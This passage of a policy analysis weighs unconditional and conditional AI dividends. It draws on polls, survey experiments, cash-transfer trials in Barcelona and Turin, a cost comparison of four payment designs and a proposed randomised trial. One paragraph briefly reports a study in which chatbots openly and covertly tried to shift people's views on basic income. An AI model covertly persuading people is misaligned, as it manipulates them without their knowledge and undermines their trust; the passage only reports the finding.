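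| American Enterprise Institute | Adults on welfare who are not disabled | Work or look for work | 75% in favour |
| Verasight, list of policies | All Americans | Nothing mentioned | 39.9% ticked it |
| Verasight, transfer of stock | The public, through a fund | Nothing mentioned | 69% in favour |

Someone can support a job guarantee for laid-off programmers without wanting the government to take a dividend away from those who decline the jobs. Welfare comes from taxes and goes to people who need help, so voters may ask whether recipients are trying to help themselves. A dividend from common property goes to rich and poor alike, and voters may see it as the return on something they own. In the Collective Intelligence Project's survey, 46 percent said people should share AI's benefits because AI is built on shared human knowledge, and 32 percent saw sharing as compensation for lost jobs.

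If 75 percent of Americans favour a work requirement for welfare and 69 percent favour a public stake in AI companies, at least 44 percent must favour both, assuming the two samples describe the same population.

The wording of the welfare question also makes the requirement sound mild. A person looking for work would meet it, but a job search alone would not normally meet the 80-hour requirement under the new Medicaid rule. Only about a third of respondents knew that Congress had recently expanded work requirements, so most were judging the principle rather than its enforcement.

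Pollsters sometimes conflate conditional and unconditional payments. In autumn 2017, Gallup asked Americans about a "universal" basic income that would go only to workers who lose their jobs to AI, and so would not be universal. Forty-eight percent supported it and 52 percent opposed it.

### Experiments that vary the condition

Researchers measure how much a condition adds to a payment's popularity by showing people versions of the payment with randomly chosen features, such as the amount, the source of the money and what recipients must do. If people rate the versions with a condition higher on average, the condition is probably the reason, because the other features vary at random.

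In survey experiments in Brazil and Turkey, Zucco, Luna and Baykal (2020) found that conditional transfers were only marginally more popular than similar unconditional ones in nationally representative samples (*Do Conditionalities Increase Support for Government Transfers?*). The difference was much larger among better-off people and among people prompted to think of themselves as different from the recipients. An earlier version of the paper, *Are conditional government transfers a politically acceptable form of redistribution?* (2017), also covered Chile and Uruguay, where the prompt did not increase the demand for conditions. It attributes this contrast to Brazil and Turkey being more diverse societies.

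Survey respondents would receive an AI dividend themselves, so they may have less reason to want conditions on it than on a programme for the poor. But those with secure jobs would easily meet a work condition, and they could still see anyone who failed it as an outsider.

In wealthy countries, the type of condition seems to matter as much as whether there is one. In *What's not to like?* (Rincón, Vlandas and Hiilamo, 2021), Finns rated randomly varied payment schemes from 0 to 10 in March 2019, soon after Finland's basic income trial ended. Among the 653 people in the analysis, schemes for people who were looking for work or unable to work averaged 4.66, schemes without conditions 4.49, and schemes that required training, education or community work 4.17.

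A duty to look for work therefore raised support by less than a fifth of a point. Even that may be an overestimate, because Rincón and colleagues' unconditional category included schemes for unemployed people with no duty to look for work, which may have been less popular than a payment to everyone. The low score for training and community work undercuts Atkinson's hope that a participation income would win over voters. Rincón and colleagues conclude that a participation income would probably be less popular in Finland than an unconditional payment.

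Germans preferred a basic income without conditions. *Between ideology and self-interest* (Busemeyer and Rinscheid, 2025) reports a survey from August 2022 in which 4,500 people each rated three randomly varied basic income schemes. Support fell when recipients had to be unemployed or seeking work, and also when they had to train or volunteer. Poorer respondents disliked conditions more than richer ones did. The most popular combination of features had 61 percent support and the least popular had 26 percent, so a poll about "basic income" in general is a poor guide to support for any particular scheme.

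Busemeyer and Rinscheid note that most studies in other European countries had found more support for conditional schemes. They suspect that Germans were reacting to the Hartz reforms of 2005, which tightened the duties of unemployed people and became deeply unpopular. A study of one country cannot confirm this. If they are right, voters who support a condition when a government introduces it could turn against it once they know someone who has had to live under it.

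Brazilians also favored some conditions over others. In *Social Acceptance of Social Transfer Policies* (2025), Roost surveyed 2,401 adults about cash transfers and found that requiring financial training or health check-ups raised support, while compulsory public work substantially lowered it. Voters may like conditions that seem to help the recipient and dislike those that look like a punishment. Dyson's compulsory service might therefore be less popular than polls about work requirements suggest.

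People who would be most affected do not necessarily see jobs and cash as rivals. *What Do Unemployed Workers Want* (Lehner, 2026) analysed a representative telephone survey of unemployed Austrians about a job guarantee and a guaranteed income. A majority supported each, with more support for jobs, and hardly anyone supported the income while opposing the jobs. Lehner randomly varied the monthly amount between €1,000, €1,500 and €2,000, but not whether people had to work for a given payment. The income would have replaced existing benefits, while the jobs would have been an addition, which could explain some of the preference for jobs.

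A small dividend might be unpopular whatever its conditions. In Finland, a symbolic payment of €200 lowered support. In Germany, support was higher for €1,200 a month than for €400, but did not rise further at €1,600. The first payments from the Sanders fund would be less than $100 a month, well below any of these amounts. However, these respondents were judging a basic income, which people expect to live on, and they may not expect to live on a dividend.

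No survey published by early December 2026 appears to have randomly varied whether an AI dividend came with a behavioural condition. Researchers could easily run one by asking some people whether they support a dividend for everyone, and others whether they support the same dividend only for adults who work, study or care for someone. They would need about 1,600 people for each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-point difference in support. They could also tell half of each group how many eligible people officials would wrongly refuse, to see whether support for the condition depends on believing it works as intended.

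### How firmly people hold these views

People can change their minds about basic income quickly. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes an experiment in which Americans talked to a chatbot that openly argued for or against basic income. Their views moved towards the chatbot's position by 0.36 standard deviations, enough to take someone from the 50th percentile to about the 64th. Two of the three questions they answered specified that people would get the money "whether or not they work". Participants answered straight after the conversation, so the effect may have faded later. The paper also found that eight weeks of hidden persuasion had little effect.

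Support for an idea can also disappear when people have to choose between it and the alternatives. *Who's in for no strings?* describes a Spanish experiment from March 2019 in which people who said they supported a basic income still preferred means-tested alternatives. The 69 percent who want a public stake in AI companies might likewise disagree once Congress has to choose between equal payments, payments to the poor and free health care.

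### Whether conditions help a programme last

A programme could last because recipients reward politicians who support it. Mexico's Progresa is a good test because the government randomised which villages joined first. In *Do Conditional Cash Transfers Affect Electoral Behavior?* (2013), Ana De La O found that villages that joined earlier had higher turnout in the 2000 presidential election and gave more votes to the ruling party.

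Kosuke Imai, Gary King and Carlos Velasco Rivera disputed this result in *Do Nonpartisan Programmatic Policies Have Partisan Electoral Effects?* (2020). After correcting the data and using different statistical methods, they found that Progresa had no effect on support for the ruling party. They also found no effect in their own large randomized trial of a Mexican health insurance programme. The ruling party lost the 2000 election in any case, and its successor kept and expanded Progresa. Parties have less reason to abolish a programme their rivals founded if it doesn't win those rivals votes.

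In Brazil, by contrast, *When Pay Outs Pay Off* (Zucco 2013) found that cash transfers won votes for the governing party's presidential candidate in 2002, 2006 and 2010, even though the governing party changed during that period. The transfers did not affect legislative elections or make people identify with a party. On this evidence, whichever party is in power has a reason to keep paying them. However, *The Electoral Effects of Conditional Cash Transfers* found that expanding Bolsa Família raised turnout but brought the government little lasting electoral reward.

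None of these studies can show whether the conditions affected how people voted, because all the recipients were in conditional programmes. An unconditional payment of the same size might have won as many votes. It might even have won more, since Brazilian voters punished the government when it enforced the rules.

Past programmes do not settle whether conditions help a programme last. In 2019 a new Mexican government ended the country's conditional cash transfer programme. The same government expanded a pension for older people that had no behavioural condition, and Mexico added the right to that pension to its constitution in 2020. Alaska's unconditional dividend has lasted since 1982, though not at its full amount.

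A work requirement may not protect a program's budget. In 1996 Congress attached strict work requirements to American cash welfare and fixed the main federal contribution at about $16.5 billion a year. Congress has never raised that sum to keep up with prices, so it now buys about half as much as it did then, even though the requirements may have made welfare more acceptable to voters.

Defenders of conditions also have a good example in the monthly payments that the United States sent to most families with children, including those with no earnings, from July to December 2021. The payments stopped when Congress did not renew them. Senator Joe Manchin, whose vote the Democrats needed, wanted a work requirement and also objected to the cost of the larger bill that contained the renewal. A work requirement might have saved the payments, though it would have excluded some of the poorest families.

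Public support for a dividend may depend more on how many people benefit than on whether it has a condition. Walter Korpi and Joakim Palme argued in 1998 that programmes that include the middle class get larger budgets than programmes only for the poor, because more voters defend them. Later researchers found a weaker relationship. If the argument is right, paying nearly everyone would give an AI dividend most of its protection. A work condition that most adults already met would not greatly reduce the number of people with a reason to defend the dividend, but the few who lost it would have little power to change the rule.

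## Four designs for the same dividend, compared

A government that wants an AI dividend to encourage training could spend the same budget in four ways. It could pay every adult equally without conditions. It could make the same payments but describe them as support for training. It could pay most of the money to everyone and the rest to people who train (a floor and top-up). Or it could pay only people who train. The budget could be $1,000 a year for each adult, as in the Sanders plan, or $12,000, as in Yang's.

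### How many people train without a rule

From 2017 to 2019, Barcelona's B-MINCOME trial gave poor households in ten neighbourhoods an average of about €490 a month. The city also offered some of these households a place in a programme, and a lottery decided which of them had to take part to keep the money.

One programme combined a 340-hour certified course with a full-time job for a year. Riutort, Laín and Julià (2023), in *Basic Income at Municipal Level*, report that 79 percent of the people who had to attend took part, compared with 72.4 percent of those who were free to decline. The other programme trained people to start cooperatives and other social enterprises, and 79.2 percent took part when required to, compared with 39.2 percent when free to decline. Chance could explain the gap of about 7 percentage points in the first programme, which had 150 households, but not the 40-point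 gap in the second, which had 100.

These figures probably show the effect of telling people they must attend, not of stopping their payments. In *The Employment Effects of Generous and Unconditional Cash Support*, Verlaat, Todeschini and Ramos (2023) found signs that the city did not enforce the requirement, and they treated all the programmes as optional in their analysis.

### The calculation

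The comparison covers 1,000 adults and rests on these assumptions:

- Everyone can have a free place on a course, which the government pays for from another budget.
- If only trainees receive the dividend, 790 people train. Without a rule, 720 would train in the unfavourable estimate and 390 in the favourable one. These are Barcelona's figures, rounded.
- The floor is three-quarters of the budget. The top-up has half the effect of the full condition, and a label has a fifth. Both fractions are guesses, since no trial has measured either one for adult training.
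- Checking costs $30 per adult, and the messages for a label cost $1.
- Officials wrongly refuse 5 percent of the people who train.
- Money that one person does not receive goes to those who qualify, so every design spends the whole budget.
- Everyone has $10,000 a year from other sources, and a 10 percent raise does everyone the same amount of good.

All four designs cost the government the same, so the cost of training more people is measured by how much less the money benefits recipients. With a budget of $12,000 per adult, the conditional dividend pays 750 people about $15,950 each and pays nothing to the other 250, of whom 210 did not train and 40 trained but could not convince an official that they had. Paying everyone about $10,455 would do recipients as much good, so the condition wastes about $1,545 per adult, including the cost of checking. Dividing the total waste across all adults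 by the number of additional trainees gives the cost per additional trainee.

| Design | Estimate | Receive the full amount | Miss some or all of it | Extra people trained | Cost of each, $1,000 dividend | Cost of each, $12,000 dividend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | Both | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| Labelled | Unfavourable | 1,000 | 0 | 14 | $70 | $70 |
| Labelled | Favourable | 1,000 | 0 | 80 | $13 | $13 |
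| Floor and top-up | Unfavourable | 717 | 283 get only the floor | 35 | $880 | $3,250 |
| Floor and top-up | Favourable | 560 | 440 get only the floor | 200 | $160 | $960 |
| Conditional | Unfavourable | 750 | 250 get nothing | 70 | $640 | $22,100 |
| Conditional | Favourable | 750 | 250 get nothing | 400 | $110 | $3,900 |

Labeling the dividend as money for training is by far the cheapest way to get one more person to train, but few people would train because of the label, and it might have no effect. If it worked as well on adults as it did on Moroccan parents, a government would have no reason to check whether recipients had trained.

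The conditional dividend trains the most people. At $1,000 it also costs less per extra trainee than the floor and top-up, because most of the cost is checking, and the top-up needs the same checks but trains half as many extra people. At $12,000 the floor and top-up costs less per extra trainee, because most of the cost is then the harm to people who receive nothing, and the floor prevents most of that harm.

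The figures for the $1,000 dividend probably overstate how well both designs that use a condition would work. The calculation assumes that a much smaller payment would attract as many people as Barcelona's, which averaged nearly €6,000 a year. For a 340-hour course, a conditional dividend of about $1,290 pays less than $4 an hour, and a top-up of about $300 pays less than $1. A small dividend could reward people for taking a short course, but it is hardly enough to reward a serious change of occupation.

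### The assumption that decides the result

In the unfavourable estimate, each extra trainee under the conditional $12,000 dividend costs $22,100. If checking were free, this would fall only to $21,700, and ending wrongful refusals would lower it to $18,200. If people had $40,000 from other sources instead of $10,000, a missed payment would hurt them less and the cost would be $7,800. The cost would fall most, to $3,900, if 390 people would have trained anyway instead of 720.

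A course that raised earnings by $1,000 a year would take about four years to repay $3,900 and 22 years to repay $22,100. This calculation favors the condition, because it counts the whole raise as a benefit that people would otherwise have overlooked.

The favourable estimate has another weakness. In Barcelona, the requirement raised participation most in the social-enterprise course, which fewer people wanted. Many joined the other programme by choice, probably because it promised a year's paid work. People may have misjudged the social-enterprise course, but they may also have been right that it would do little for them. A large increase in attendance may therefore bring little benefit for each extra trainee.

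Fewer people train if nobody offers them a place on a course. OpenResearch's *Education & Job Training* reports that in the American trial of $1,000 a month, recipients were 3.3 percentage points more likely than the control group to pursue education or job training in the final year. That 14 percent increase implies rates of about 24 percent in the control group and 27 percent among recipients. According to CBPP's *With Stronger Income Support, Young Adults Shifted Focus From Work to School*, participants in their 20s accounted for the rise in education. Young parents may respond more strongly. Economic Security Project's *Guaranteed Income* reports that cash more than doubled their applications to education or training in Baltimore, though this counts applications rather than completed courses.

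If only 270 of 1,000 adults would train without a rule, a condition could lead more people to train, but it may also leave more people without money. If the rule again added 400 trainees, for a total of 670, more than 360 people would go unpaid, and each extra trainee would cost about $6,000 with the $12,000 budget.

### What a floor protects, and what it gives up

If officials wrongly refuse someone the conditional $12,000 dividend, that person lives on $10,000, while recipients have almost $26,000. With a floor of $9,000, the same mistake leaves the person with $19,000, while people who receive the top-up have $23,000 to $24,000. The mistake still costs the person more than $4,000, but it is much less likely to make them miss rent.

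The incentive is weaker, though perhaps by less than half. With the $12,000 budget, the top-up is about $4,000, more than most people would need to attend a short course. If it were as effective as the condition, each extra trainee would cost about $1,450 in the unfavourable estimate and $250 in the favourable one. Finland's small daily supplements for attending job programmes also suggest people respond to modest top-ups.

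Checking costs as much with a floor as without one, because officials still have to decide which courses count, collect attendance records, hear appeals and hire contractors. At $30 a person, this would use up 12 percent of the $250 set aside for top-ups from a $1,000 dividend. Once the system exists, a later government can also lower the floor and raise the top-up without building anything new.

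The next table applies the four tests to each design. The ranges run from the unfavourable to the favourable estimate, per 1,000 adults.

| Design | Added effect | Paternalism | Administrative capture | Political legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | None, by definition | Leaves the choice to the recipient | Politicians can still change the amount or exclude groups | Alaska's has lasted since 1982, at varying amounts |
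| Labelled | 14 to 80 more trained, if the guess is right | Advice without a penalty | Adds little, since nobody checks compliance | Nobody has tested it for a dividend |
| Floor and top-up | 35 to 200 more trained | Steers people with a quarter of the money | Needs full checking, but one official can withhold only the top-up | Could appeal to both sides, but nobody has tested it for a dividend |
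| Conditional | 70 to 400 more trained | Steers people with all of the money | One official can stop a person's whole payment | Americans favour work rules for welfare; Finns rated training conditions below no conditions |

### Programmes with a floor and top-up

Catalonia's guaranteed citizenship income, a benefit for poor households, is close to a floor and top-up. Verlaat and colleagues report that it started at €564 a month for a single person, of which €150 depended on following an employment plan. Someone who ignored the plan could lose about a quarter of the benefit. The rest was also conditional, because recipients had to stay registered with the employment service and accept suitable jobs.

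In July 2023, Germany began adding €150 a month to the basic benefit of people who took courses leading to a qualification. EN-Kreis' *Merkblatt Weiterbildungsgeld* (2023), a leaflet from a district authority, lists retraining for recognised occupations, certified partial qualifications and preparation for external examinations among the eligible courses. People who declined a course lost only the chance of the extra money, although the basic benefit came with its own duties. IAB, a German institute for employment research, expects the final evaluation of the wider benefit reform in December 2026.

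### Cash with compulsory courses in Turin

A smaller trial in Turin had the same three kinds of group as Zomba's. In 2016 a charitable foundation randomly divided about 1,500 poor families with young children among cash alone, cash with compulsory courses, and neither. The payments were €2,500 to €3,500 a year, worth up to 75 percent of an average family's earnings (Del Boca, Pronzato and Sorrenti, 2020, *Cash Transfer Programs and Household Labor Supply*). In the group with compulsory courses, one member of each family had to attend two courses of five two-hour meetings each. For almost all of these families, at least one course covered looking for work or combining a job with child care.

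Families received the first €500 before attending anything. The foundation paid the next instalment only after someone had attended at least 75 percent of the first course. More than 85 percent of families took part in each course.

A year later, fathers in the group with courses were 14 percent more likely to have a job than fathers in either of the other groups. The courses had no effect on mothers' employment. Aparicio Fenoll and Quaranta (2022), in *How to Best Fight Poverty*, found a similar pattern in social security records. Compared with no programme, cash with courses raised annual earnings by €434 in 2016 and €552 in 2019, while cash alone had no clear effect. Among men, cash with courses raised earnings by €1,030 in 2016 and €1,436 in 2019, more than cash alone did in either year.

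This trial is the best evidence that a dividend combined with a short course might help people find work. It is weak evidence for making the course a condition, because the foundation never told the families who received unconditional cash that the courses existed. Many might have attended if they had known. The trial therefore measures the combined effect of offering a course and requiring it.

Barcelona's results were less encouraging. After about two years, main recipients in households that received cash were 20 percent less likely to work than those in the control group. Verlaat and colleagues found that being assigned to the social-enterprise programme or a community programme did not prevent the fall. Riutort and colleagues report clearer evidence of a fall where programmes were optional than where they were compulsory, but this does not prove that the effects differed. The city also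 reduced some households' payments by a euro for every euro they earned, which a universal dividend would not do.

### Cash and training for workers displaced by AI

In March 2026, two American non-profits began a pilot called the AI Dividend for people who had lost pay, jobs or opportunities to AI. BIEN (2026), a network that promotes basic income, reports that 25 to 50 people were to receive $1,000 a month for a year with no conditions. The first $300,000 would cover 25 people, and the organisers hoped to raise enough from AI companies to distribute $3 million during the year. 凤凰网 reports that the pilot also includes skills training and job coaching. Moneywise quotes one organiser saying it "combines cash with reskilling so workers can actually figure out what's next".

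The pilot offers training but doesn't make the money depend on it, so it resembles a labelled dividend with a course attached. It may show what displaced workers want to learn, but it is far too small to show whether requiring training would get more of them to finish a course.

A much larger effort funds training but not a dividend. In June, Boak (2026) reported in *AI is plowing through the workplace* that RAISE US, a non-profit led by former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, had started with more than $500 million for new forms of education and training. Its first partners are Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah, and large employers such as Amazon and Microsoft. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic, another partner, acknowledged in an August paper that large government training programmes had not produced lasting gains in employment or income. A pilot of this size could test whether giving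 people cash leads to better results.

### A trial that would answer the question

The trial would recruit recently laid-off workers in occupations exposed to AI, as well as a random sample of other adults, since both would receive a national dividend. A lottery would assign them to five groups. One would receive a token payment, and the others would receive an unconditional dividend, a labelled one, a floor and top-up, or a conditional one. The maximum payment would be the same in all four dividend groups, so the conditional dividend would not look more effective merely because it was larger.

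All five groups would need the same free courses and the same information about them. This would correct the main problem in Turin and separate the effect of the requirement from that of the offer. Running the four designs at both $1,000 and $12,000 a year would require nine groups, including one token-payment group shared by both amounts.

Researchers would need about 1,600 people in each group, or 14,400 in total, to have a good chance of detecting a 5-percentage-point difference in course completion rates. Three years of payments would cost up to $250 million, not counting courses and administration. That is about seven times what the American trial of $1,000 a month paid its main group.

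Detecting a realistic effect on employment would take far more people. *Evaluating the Impact of Rhode Island's Self-Sustaining Reemployment Services and Eligibility Assessment* (Li, Pearson-Merkowitz and Yokum, 2026) covers 23,549 people claiming unemployment benefits. Being selected for a programme that helps claimants return to work raised reemployment by 1.5 percentage points and annual wages by $1,153. The dividend trial could need more than 17,000 people in each group to detect a 1.5-point difference. Researchers could afford a trial of that size with a dividend of $1,000 a year but probably not with one of $12,000, so they might test the larger dividend's effect on training and leave small effects on employment uncertain.

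Li and colleagues also had to account for the week in which each person entered the lottery to avoid a biased comparison. A dividend trial that recruited laid-off workers over many months would need to take the same precaution.

Investigators should use course records to measure attendance, because girls in Zomba often reported being in school when they were not. They should use payroll records for earnings, and surveys for hardship, unpaid care and whether people thought the course was worth their time. They should also examine a random sample of refusals to find out how many were wrong, and record the hours officials spend on checking.

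To find out whether trainees merely take jobs that others would have got, the trial should offer training places to most displaced workers in some towns and to few in others, then compare total employment in the two groups of towns.

Payments should last three years, and follow-up should last at least five. The men's gains in Turin were still growing two years after the payments ended, while most of the gains in Zomba had disappeared by then. Researchers could promise ten years of payments to a randomly chosen minority, because people may decide differently about taking a long course if they expect the money to continue than if they know it will soon stop.
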